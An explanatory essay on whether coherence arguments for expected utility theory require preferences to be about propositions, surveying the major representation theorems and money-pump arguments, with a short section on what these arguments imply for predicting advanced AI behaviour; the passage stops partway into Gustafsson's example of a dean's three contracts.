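# Do coherence arguments for expected utility require preferences to be about propositions?

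## Preferences, propositions and three senses of the question

Decision theory is the study of how the beliefs, desires and choices of an agent (anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act) ought to fit together. Under its orthodox rule, expected utility theory, an agent who is uncertain how things will turn out should multiply the value it places on each possible result of an option by that result's probability, add these up, and prefer the option with the highest total. Many defences of the rule are coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate certain conditions can suffer an avoidable loss.

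Coherence arguments start from preferences, and a preference is always for one item over another. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), take these items to be propositions, roughly claims that something is the case, while economists commonly take them to be bundles of goods. In everyday talk, people use "preference" more loosely than either group, and it is not obvious that coherence arguments apply to preferences in this looser sense.

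### Propositions and attitudes

Some attitudes are easier to express as attitudes to propositions than others. If a farmer wants it to rain, the object of her desire can be written as a that-clause, "that it rain", which will turn out true or false. Her son wants a bicycle, which is neither true nor false, but we can guess that the clause would be "that he have one". It is harder to guess the clause when Tom likes Sally, because no particular claim about her seems to be what he likes. A neighbour who prefers tea to coffee has a preference with two objects, neither of which is a claim.

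A proposition is what a that-clause names, and it can be true or false. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and so do people today who speak no Italian. On the view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, they all believe the same proposition. People can also take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, Mary may believe that world peace is possible while John only hopes that it is.

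Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they are commonly taken to be sets of possible worlds, which are abstract representations of how things are or could be. The proposition that it rains at noon is the set of all worlds in which it rains at noon, and it is true if the actual world is in that set. This suits decision theory because probabilities are naturally assigned to sets, and "or" and "not" become union and complement. On the rival account, a proposition is built from parts, much as a sentence is built from words. The proposition that Tom likes Sally contains Tom, Sally and the relation of liking, in a certain order. The accounts disagree, for example, about whether the claims that 7 + 5 = 12 and that no bachelor is married are the same proposition. Both claims are true in every possible world,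 so they are the same if propositions are sets of worlds, but not if propositions have structure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out a well-known puzzle that shows why the choice of account matters. Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, although the two claims are true in exactly the same worlds because they are about the same man. Philosophers of language use the case to test theories of belief, but it also raises a problem for preference. Suppose that Lois would rather dine with Superman than with Clark Kent. If propositions are sets of worlds, she prefers a proposition to itself, which the standard definition of strict preference forbids. Treating propositions as structured solves the problem only if their parts include ways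 of thinking about a person, which was roughly Frege's solution. If the part is simply the man, dining with Superman and dining with Clark Kent are still the same proposition.

A propositional attitude is a mental state whose object is a proposition. In *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* (2015), Alex Grzankowski recommends finding the object by asking what the person believes, wants or likes, and distinguishing the answer from what the state is about. Someone who believes that grass is green has a belief about grass, but the object of her belief is the proposition that grass is green. If Tom likes Sally, the object is Sally herself, so his liking appears to be an objectual attitude, a mental state whose object is a thing, a person or a property rather than a proposition about it. Mendelovici (2017), in *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects*, also includes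 kinds among the possible objects, which would cover a fear of snakes in general.

Philosophers dispute whether there are objectual attitudes. Propositionalism is the view that all attitudes directed at something are fundamentally propositional. A propositionalist may analyse Jack's fear of Jill as the fear that Jill will hurt him, and the search for water as an effort to bring it about that one finds water. Grzankowski points out that the ordinary reasoning for thinking that belief relates a person to a proposition works just as well for thinking that other attitudes relate a person to an object. If John believes that grass is green, there is something that John believes; likewise, if Sally loves Nelson Mandela, there is someone whom Sally loves. This parallel puts the burden on propositionalists to explain why such attitudes only appear to be objectual, but it does not show that they cannot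 do so.

### Preference and its axioms

Preference is comparative. To want something, or to think it good, is to evaluate one item, whereas to prefer is to rank one item above another. The ranking belongs to the agent, so that it may differ from what is better in fact. (Whether it is a state of mind or only a pattern in what the agent chooses is a further dispute.)

A traveller is considering Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff for a holiday. She weakly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam if she ranks Bangkok at least as high. She strictly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam if she weakly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam but not Amsterdam to Bangkok. She is indifferent between them if she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of cities, she weakly prefers one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever she weakly prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok,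 she also weakly prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and likewise for the cities in any other order.

A person may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend, without finding them equally bad. Her preferences are then incomplete. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, holds that there are compelling grounds for transitivity but that completeness "cannot plausibly be said to be a requirement of rationality", since people often cannot reach a judgement, or do not need one. His definitions of both conditions apply to any set of objects, not only to propositions.

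A utility function assigns each item a number, with higher numbers for items the agent ranks higher. If the traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Theorists use gambles to give the distances between the numbers a meaning. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

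A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms, usually including completeness and transitivity, can be described as maximizing expected utility. Some of these theorems also derive probabilities from the preferences, and theorists interpret those probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief. Neither kind of theorem shows that the agent performs any calculation.

A coherence argument gives a reason to satisfy the axioms. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam and prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She swaps Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, then gives up Cardiff and a small sum for Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket and less money, though she liked every trade when she made it.

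### What "require" can mean

Suppose Ann prefers apples to pears. Do the coherence arguments require this to be, properly described, a preference about propositions? This question could be about the theorems, the trades or Ann's own mind, and these three senses need to be considered separately.

In the mathematical sense, the question is whether the representation theorems hold only when the ranked items are propositions. Richard Jeffrey (1974), in *Frameworks for preference*, asked a similar question: if someone prefers *p* to *q*, "what sorts of entities are the prospects *p* and *q*?" A prospect is whatever a theory lets preferences rank. The simplest theorem puts very little restriction on what prospects can be. If Ann's ranking of an apple, a pear and a plum is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it, because the proof uses only the order of the items. But these numbers can't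 be used to rank gambles, and a theorem about expected utility needs a richer set of prospects. Jeffrey described three proposals for that set. Leonard Savage had used functions that assign a consequence to each state of nature, which he called acts. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker used propositions, some of which describe the agent's own acts. Balch and Fishburn had more recently proposed pairs of an act and an event, together with gambles over such pairs.

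In the applied sense, the question is whether the trading arguments work only if propositions describe what changes hands. Suppose somebody offers Ann an apple in return for her pear and one cent. If she is about to eat lunch, she will probably accept. If she has half a pear tart in the oven, she will probably refuse, but that would not show that she had stopped preferring apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences raises the same difficulty about the economist's bundles of goods, since whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists have tried to solve this by adding a function from goods to what a household produces with them, but such functions are hard to determine, and many find it simpler to rank states of the world. By the same reasoning, one might say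 that Ann trades for the proposition that she eats an apple at lunch today and is a cent poorer. Or one might say that "an apple, now, to eat" is specific enough and still describes an object rather than a proposition.

In the psychological sense, the question is whether Ann's own state of mind must have propositional content. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of the logic of preference, discussed the same example in a passage that Kevin Mulligan quotes at length in *Is preference primitive?* "What is a person doing when he prefers apples to pears?" von Wright asked. Perhaps, he answered, the person prefers the taste of apples. A taste is a quality of the fruit, and to prefer one quality to another is, roughly, to prefer a state in which the first is present to a state in which the second is. In that case the preference between fruits rests on a preference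 between states of affairs, though von Wright did not claim that this must always be so.

Mulligan resists the reduction. He distinguishes preferring that something be the case, preferring to do something, and preferring one object to another, and he argues that the last can explain the others. Someone asked why she prefers living in Sweden to living in France may sensibly reply that she prefers Sweden to France. If that reply gives her reason, the preference between countries cannot just be the preference about where to live, because nothing is a reason for itself. The argument works only if the reply is a real explanation, and a sceptic could take it as shorthand for a set of preferences about what to do in the two countries. Mulligan concedes that activities in both countries may have caused the preference between them, but he denies that this settles what the preference is.

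The answer in Ann's case can therefore differ across the three senses. Somebody might hold that the theorems apply to any items with the right order and the right supply of gambles, that the trades make sense only under propositional descriptions, and that Ann simply likes apples more than pears, with no thought that anything be the case. Another person might accept von Wright's view of Ann's mind and still let the theorems apply to fruit. A third could require propositions in the theorem without placing them in Ann's mind, by treating them as the theorist's way of describing her, just as a physicist can report a kettle's temperature with a number without supposing that there are numbers in the water. Whether such a description would capture everything that matters about Ann's liking for apples is a separate question, which depends on what liking is.

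## What the representation theorems let preferences range over

A theorem about expected utility must cover options whose results are uncertain, so it needs a way to build uncertain prospects out of simpler ones. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries that assign given probabilities to outcomes, Frank Ramsey used bets on propositions, Leonard Savage used functions from states of the world to outcomes, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker joined propositions with "or". How closely the ranked items must resemble propositions depends on the construction.

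### Lotteries and other mixtures

In the theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, an agent ranks lotteries. A lottery gives each of finitely many prizes a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The prizes can be anything, but if the set of lotteries contains two lotteries, it must also contain every gamble that has those two as its prizes.

In 1953 the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor showed that the theorem depends on little besides this closure. They started from any non-empty set whose members one can mix. Write (x, λ, y) for the mixture that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. The set must contain such a mixture for every two members and every λ from 0 to 1, and, as Fishburn explains in *Subjective Expected Utility*, the mixtures must obey three rules:

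- (x, 1, y) = x. A gamble that is certain to yield the apple is just the apple.
- (x, λ, y) = (y, 1 − λ, x). The order in which one names the prizes makes no difference.
- ((x, λ, y), μ, y) = (x, λμ, y). A half chance of a 60 per cent chance of the apple, with an orange in every other case, is a 30 per cent chance of the apple.

The agent's ranking of this set must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy two further axioms, independence and continuity. Herstein and Milnor's version of independence concerns only even chances. If the agent is indifferent between x and z, then for any y she is indifferent between an even chance of x or y and an even chance of z or y. Continuity rules out sudden jumps. In the form that Qin and Shubik (2015) give, the set of probabilities at which a mixture of x and y is at least as good as z must be closed (it must contain its own boundary points), and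 so must the set at which the mixture is no better than z. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility* that Herstein and Milnor chose this formulation to state continuity without first assuming which lotteries lie close to which.

Given these axioms, there is a utility function u such that

u(x, λ, y) = λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y),

and the theorist's only freedom is to choose its zero and its unit. Let Ann's apple have utility 1 and her orange 0. Continuity guarantees that some chance of the apple, with the orange otherwise, is exactly as good to her as the pear. If that chance is 60 per cent, the pear has utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. On a scale that gives the apple 20 and the orange 10, the pear would have 16, and both scales describe the same preferences.

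Independence then determines how Ann must rank gambles she has never considered. Suppose somebody offers her a pear or an orange on the toss of a coin. She is indifferent between the pear and the 60 per cent gamble, so she must be indifferent between the toss and an even chance of that gamble or an orange, which is a 30 per cent chance of the apple. If she prefers the toss to a 40 per cent chance of the apple, no utility function fits her preferences.

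Some people reject continuity because they think $10 is not worth any chance of death, however small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up $10. If someone did refuse every such gamble, a single real number could not measure how bad death was for her, and the theorist would need lists of numbers or non-standard numbers.

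Closure under mixing is also open to doubt. O'Callaghan takes up von Neumann and Morgenstern's example of a glass of milk, a glass of tea and a cup of coffee, and observes that people often have to choose between mixtures of milk and tea, but not between mixtures of tea and coffee. He extends Herstein and Milnor's theorem to "partial mixture sets", in which some pairs have no mixture.

The drinks also show how little the mathematics requires of a "mixture". Let λ be the proportion of milk in a jug of milk and tea. These blends obey all three rules, since adding tea multiplies the proportion of milk just as a second gamble multiplies a probability. Independence would be a bad axiom for blends, because a person can like milk and like tea but dislike the two together. It is more plausible for gambles because Ann will get only one of the prizes, so an orange she does not get cannot spoil the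 pear she does get.

A propositionalist could answer that a 60 per cent chance of an apple is a 60 per cent chance that Ann gets the apple. This is the natural reading, and it is hard to see what else the probability would attach to. But the proof doesn't use it. The set contains items for the apple and for gambles on it, but it need not contain an item for Ann's not getting the apple, which any system of propositions would have to include.

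### Ramsey's bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, as a roulette wheel does, but most choices do not. Ramsey had already proposed in 1926 to measure an agent's degrees of belief and utilities together, using only her preferences. According to Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Ramsey's axioms amount to a somewhat incomplete representation theorem. Ramsey's agent ranks both outcomes and bets on propositions, such as "an apple if it rains tomorrow, an orange if it does not".

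Ann might choose a bet of this kind because she thinks rain is likely, or because an apple would console her for the rain. To rule out the second explanation, Ramsey began with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to the agent. The proposition that a certain coin lands heads is probably neutral for Ann. Suppose that she prefers apples to oranges but is indifferent between "apple if heads, orange if tails" and "orange if heads, apple if tails". Ramsey would conclude that she believes to degree 1/2 that the coin will land heads.

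The coin now serves as a measuring device. If Ann finds a plum exactly as good as "apple if heads, orange if tails", the plum lies halfway between the two and has utility 0.5. If she finds a fig exactly as good as "plum if heads, orange if tails", the fig has utility 0.25. With enough prizes on the scale, Ramsey could return to the rain. Suppose that Ann is indifferent between the fig and "apple if it rains tomorrow, orange if not". Her degree of belief in rain is then the number P for which P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = 0.25. More generally, if she is indifferent between d and a bet that yields c if A is true and e if it is false,

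P(A) = (u(d) − u(e)) / (u(c) − u(e)).

Bets on bets yield conditional probabilities in a similar way. But, as Fishburn warns, inferences from bets to beliefs make good sense only if the prizes include everything the agent values. If Ann likes apples better on wet days, the prize in the last bet has to be an apple on a wet day.

Ramsey's procedure needs propositions as the conditions of bets, but its calculation allows the prizes to be objects such as fruit. The procedure requires infinitely many prizes, with utilities that leave no gaps on the scale. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes later used a finite set of prizes by assuming that the prizes' utilities are equally spaced. Elliott has proved a version of Ramsey's theorem that does not need ethically neutral propositions.

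### Savage's acts

Savage, a statistician, published *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He divided the world into states, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and consequences, which are what she finally cares about. What she ranks are acts, the functions that give each state a consequence. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, is the function that assigns a very comfortable walk to the states without rain and a miserable wet one to the states with rain. The expected utility of an act f is

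U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

If the very comfortable walk has utility 1, the wet one 0, and a walk with an umbrella 0.7 in any weather, then at a 40 per cent chance of rain, walking without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This is less than 0.7, so the walker should take the umbrella.

Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to find probabilities, whereas Savage started with probabilities. He called a set of states an event, and he took an agent to think one event more probable than another if she would rather stake a good prize on it. One of his axioms ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prize. Another requires that a preference between two acts stay the same when the consequence on a small enough event is replaced by any other, however good or bad. The agent must therefore recognize events of arbitrarily small probability, which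 a long series of coin tosses would supply. Once he had the probabilities, Savage could treat acts with finitely many possible consequences as lotteries and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states the result that an agent who satisfies all seven of his postulates has a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function.

The best-known of the postulates is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some event, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. A problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais puts the principle under strain. Somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the agent chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4:

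| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since L2 guarantees $2,400, and L3 to L4, since both are risky and L3 has the larger prize. L1 and L2 differ only on tickets 1 to 34, where L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4. The sure-thing principle and independence therefore both rule out this pair of preferences. No utility function can accommodate them either, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

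The principle makes sense only for prospects that have parts. It requires that two acts can agree in one event and differ in another, and that the ranked set include the acts that result from replacing the part they share. An apple has no such parts, although an act can assign an apple to an event.

Many philosophers take a proposition to be a set of states, so Savage's events are in effect propositions. The formal theory doesn't specify what his consequences are, and it requires only two, such as an apple and an orange. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, stresses that Savage's theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, not to consequences or acts, so the model includes the walker's degree of belief that it will rain but not her degree of belief that she will take her umbrella. Savage's theory therefore requires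 the objects of belief, but not the objects of desire, to be like propositions.

### Constant acts

Savage defines preferences between consequences in terms of preferences between acts. The agent prefers an apple to a pear if she prefers the act that yields an apple in every state to the act that yields a pear in every state. These are constant acts, and he needs one for each consequence. He assumes much more than that, since his agent ranks every function from states to consequences. According to *Great Expectations. Part I*, his reason is that somebody could question the agent about any two of these functions.

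Constant acts are harmless when the consequences are pieces of fruit, since a greengrocer can promise Ann an apple whatever the weather. But another of Savage's axioms, state neutrality, requires the agent to rank two consequences in the same order whichever state obtains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a drink for the weekend prefers lemonade if it is hot and cocoa if it is cold. Her preferences are reasonable, but they violate state neutrality if the consequences are simply the two drinks. The obvious remedy is to describe the consequences more fully, as "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather", for example. But then the constant act for "lemonade in hot weather" would have to yield lemonade in hot weather even when the weather is cold, so nobody could perform it.

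The same thing happens when one defends the sure-thing principle against Allais by counting "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". No act could yield the longer outcome where no sure $2,400 was on offer. So the axioms are most plausible when consequences are full descriptions of everything the agent cares about, but the assumption that all the required acts exist is most plausible when consequences are bare things. In Ann's case, Savage's theorem therefore suits a preference between fruits better than a preference between complete propositions. However, it also assumes that people value a fruit the same way in every state of the world, and few do.

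Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. Savage was not much troubled by it, since he thought the comparisons were conceptually reasonable even when the acts were fictitious. Jeffrey, in *Frameworks for preference*, called Savage's system unacceptable because he thought an agent's choice ought to rank at or near the top of the prospects she takes to be real options. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, traces the conflict to Savage's assumption that every function from events to consequences is an act. He argues that this assumption prevents Savage from requiring consequences to be maximally specific, which Ramsey's theory can do without difficulty.

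*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, 2018) proves that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent is not indifferent between them and that the theorist needs utilities only for acts with finitely many possible consequences. The two acts fix a utility scale, and other consequences can then be placed on it even if they are not available in every state. For example, the two acts could be winning a dollar and winning nothing, since either can happen in hot or cold weather, and nobody has to imagine hot-weather lemonade in the cold. The result removes Savage's implausible requirement of a constant act for every consequence while keeping his division between states and consequences.

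In 1971, R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz let an act assign consequences to only some of the states, those that are relevant if the agent adopts it, so that no act has to assign hot-weather consequences to cold weather. Two acts defined on separate events can then combine into one act defined on both. One of their axioms requires an agent who is indifferent between the two acts to be indifferent between either of them and the combination. This is a form of averaging, the condition on which Jeffrey's theory rests.

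### Propositions throughout

Jeffrey removed the division between states, acts and consequences. In his theory, "it rains", "the agent takes her umbrella" and "the agent enjoys her walk" are all propositions, and the agent can have a degree of belief in each and a degree of desire for each. An act is a proposition that she can make true. Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory and presented it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

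Probabilities and desirabilities in this theory combine through the word "or". If A and B cannot both be true,

Des(A or B) = (P(A)Des(A) + P(B)Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which can come true with or without cramp. If a swim without cramp has desirability 10 and probability 0.27, and a swim with cramp has desirability −20 and probability 0.03, then the desirability of the swim is (0.27 × 10 + 0.03 × (−20)) / 0.30 = 7. Equivalently, the probability of cramp given a swim is 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, so the desirability is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

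In Jeffrey's theory, the weights are always conditional on the proposition being evaluated. A smoker deciding whether to quit can therefore let her chance of a long life depend on what she does. In Savage's theory, she would have to find states that her choice does not affect, such as her body's tendency to react badly to smoke. Some decision theorists object that conditional probabilities can reflect mere correlation between an act and a good result. Broome grants that this may count against Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but he thinks it does not count against the theory as an account of how good things are from the agent's point of view.

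The characteristic axiom is averaging. If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must lie strictly between them in her ranking. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must be indifferent among all three. Jeffrey explained this in terms of news. If you would be happier to learn that A is true than that B is, you would also be happier to learn that A is true than to learn only that one of them is.

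Averaging is much weaker than independence. A gamble can attach any probability to any prize, so independence covers mixtures that the agent would have to invent, such as fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads. Broome points out that a coin cannot determine the weather, so to rank such a gamble a person must imagine causal relations she does not believe in. In "A or B", by contrast, A and B are weighted by the probabilities the agent already gives them. Averaging also does not directly rule out the common preferences in Allais's problem. The agent never has to consider hot weather in the cold, because the ranking leaves out propositions she regards as impossible.

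The theory still needs a rich set of propositions. The set must contain the negation of every proposition in it and the disjunction of any collection of incompatible propositions in it. The ranking covers everything in the set except the impossible proposition, and every proposition it covers must divide into more specific ones. The swim with a cramp divides into cases in which the swimmer drowns and cases in which she does not, and any case divides according to how some coin would land. The ranking therefore contains no single possible worlds and no outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs, which is what Savage's consequences were meant to be.

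### Impartiality and the price of propositions

Bolker's theorem has one more axiom, impartiality, which makes it possible to tell from an agent's preferences whether she considers two propositions equally probable. Suppose she is indifferent between two incompatible propositions A and B, both of desirability 0, and a third proposition C, incompatible with both, has desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, then "A or C" has desirability (0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 10)/0.4 = 5. If B also has probability 0.2, "B or C" has desirability 5 as well, but if B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability 2/0.5 = 4. The agent is therefore indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when she considers A and B equally probable. The impartiality axiom requires this test to give the same result for every other proposition that could replace C.

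Jeffrey did not claim that the axiom was obvious, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it." The encyclopedia entry offers a better defence: a reasonable agent would fail the test with C only if she thought A and B unequally probable, and in that case she should fail it with other propositions too. This is persuasive for someone who already has degrees of belief, but less so for someone who hoped to define them in terms of preferences, because the defence takes them for granted.

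Even with impartiality, the theorem does not yield a unique probability function. Suppose Ann gives a dry picnic probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and a wet one probability 0.6 and desirability −2. The average desirability is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. Now multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + d/6, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The dry picnic gets probability 0.6 and desirability 2, and the wet one gets probability 0.4 and desirability −3. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because the average desirability was 0. Each proposition's product of probability and desirability is unchanged, and so is the order of desirabilities. The new numbers therefore represent Ann's preferences exactly as well as the old ones, although she expects rain only on the old ones.

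The trick works only if the multiplying factor stays positive, which in this example means that nothing may be as bad as −6. If an agent's desirabilities have no limit in either direction, every factor except 1 turns negative somewhere, so the agent's probabilities are unique again. Otherwise the ambiguity remains, which matters most to economists who hold that preferences are the only evidence of belief. According to the encyclopedia entry, this may be one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce concludes instead that reasonable conditions on preference should not be expected to settle what someone believes, and that one can add conditions on comparative belief directly. Richard Bradley has shown that adding conditionals to the set of propositions can also restore uniqueness.

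Bradley suggests reading each of Savage's acts as a bundle of conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, a miserable walk will result, and if it does not, a very comfortable one will". Savage's formula then applies to bundles of conditionals and Jeffrey's to disjunctions, and both are special cases of one larger theory. A propositionalist may welcome this, because it turns Savage's functions into something sentences can express. But Bradley's conditionals do not fully obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not", so they are not simply more sets of possible worlds.

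### Bolker's structures without truth

Jeffrey meant the items in his ranking to be propositions, but Bolker's proof uses only their algebra, so it also applies to items that are neither true nor false, such as parcels of land that a farmer ranks by yield per acre. She can join parcels, take what remains when she removes one, and divide any parcel into smaller ones. If one parcel has 10 acres that yield 3 tonnes each and another has 30 acres that yield 1 tonne each, together they yield 60 tonnes on 40 acres, or 1.5 tonnes per acre, which is between 3 and 1 as averaging requires. Impartiality also holds, since it amounts to a test for equal acreage. Acreage corresponds to probability, and yield per acre corresponds to desirability.

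Bolker himself went further at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, pointing out in *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998) that in quantum mechanics the subspaces of a Hilbert space (a kind of vector space, often with infinitely many dimensions) play the role that sets of states play in classical physics. The expected value of a measurable quantity is still an average over them, but subspaces do not combine as sets do. The smallest subspace that contains two others usually contains much that is in neither, as the plane through two crossing lines contains more than the lines. Bolker had aimed to prove theorems about averaging in this setting in the 1960s, and in 1998 he still presented the question of whether there is a "noncommutative logic of decision" as an open challenge. He also asked how much decision theory one could do without impartiality, which he compared to Euclid's parallel postulate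 and described as a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles.

Jeffrey wanted the same items to be objects of both belief and desire, so the farmer and subspace examples do not show that his own application can do without propositions. Nobody has a degree of belief in a field, so acreage cannot be a degree of belief, even though it fits the formula. The items have to be propositions because the number P is interpreted as a degree of belief. If one wanted only to represent the ranking, they would not have to be.

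### What each axiom needs

Sorting the requirements by axiom avoids the impression that an agent who obeys "the axioms" must have preferences of one particular kind:

| Axiom | What the ranked set must supply | Place for things such as fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | Any items | As ranked items |
| Independence and continuity | A mixture for every pair of items and every probability | As ranked items, alongside gambles on them |
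| Ramsey's axioms | Bets on propositions, and prizes that differ by arbitrarily small steps | As prizes |
| Sure-thing principle | Acts that agree in one event and differ in another | As consequences |
| State neutrality | Acts that yield the same consequence throughout an event | As consequences, if their order of value never varies with the state |
| Averaging | A disjunction, or an operation like it, for every pair of incompatible items | None, since a single apple and a single pear have no disjunction |
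| Impartiality | Disjunctions of incompatible items with various third items | None, for the same reason |

The entries in the middle column are assumptions about the range of prospects, and their failure does not make an agent irrational. Ann could rank three pieces of fruit and nothing else without making any mistake. Fishburn notes that theorists who want simple, appealing axioms have to assume a very rich set of prospects, while those who want a theory that fits the few options of an ordinary decision need complicated axioms. Marcel Richter found necessary and sufficient conditions for finite sets of states and consequences, but he had to state them in terms of abstract polynomial rings, and it is hard to imagine anyone recognizing them as demands of reason.

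If somebody offers Ann gambles on fruit, a coherence argument for independence might persuade her to rank them as independence requires. It would give her no reason to adopt averaging for disjunctions, or to think of an apple as the proposition that she has one. To give her such a reason, one would have to show either that her degrees of belief and her preferences must have the same objects, as Jeffrey thought, or that "an apple" is too thin a description of what she stands to gain.

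## What a money pump assumes about the things traded

If Ann's preferences violate an axiom, a representation theorem may show that no utility function fits them, but not that she will be worse off. Persuading her to change her preferences requires a further argument that connects the violation with a loss, usually a money pump. A money pump consists of trades, so it depends on what Ann gives up and what she gets.

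### Theorems and arguments

People often conflate theorems with money pumps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that, in his view, appeal to theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that none of the results people cite is such a theorem.

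The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker are not about losses. Dutch book arguments aim to show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, comes closest to linking expected utility with avoiding losses. Roughly, it shows that an agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that preferences should be complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which in Thornley's view rest on substantive assumptions that might be false.

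Several commenters on the essay thought the dispute was only about the term "coherence theorem". One compared the essay's argument to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley replied that people may use the term as they like, but that the claim about dominated strategies is still mistaken.

Another reader answered with a small theorem. Suppose that for any two possible worlds there is a sum the agent would pay to move from one to the other, which is negative if she would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that her payments never add up to more than zero on a round trip. Then if she would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, she must demand money to move from world 3 back to world 1, since otherwise the round trip would cost her something. This connects loss with the structure of preferences.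 Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility theory requires. The result also depends heavily on the set-up. Every move has a price, so the agent's preferences have no gaps, and the things she ranks are whole possible worlds, only one of which can be actual. A critic who doubts these assumptions can doubt that the theorem applies to anyone.

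The dispute matters to people trying to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that such a system would maximize expected utility, because otherwise it would have vulnerabilities that made it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In his example, someone with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings pays a penny over three trades and ends up with the topping she started with. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the related conclusion that coherence pushes AI systems towards consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

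The philosopher Adam Bales thinks that the simplest form of the argument about AI fails. Nobody has a true money pump for the continuity axiom. A capable system might also remain exploitable, because satisfying the axioms takes computing power and there may be nobody in a position to exploit the system. Companies, for instance, survive even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. And one can't predict anything about what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility, unless one also knows something about its utility function. Bales allows that the pressure to be competent may still push AI systems closer to expected utility theory, especially where exploitation is a real risk.

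### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a story from 1955 about a dean who has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

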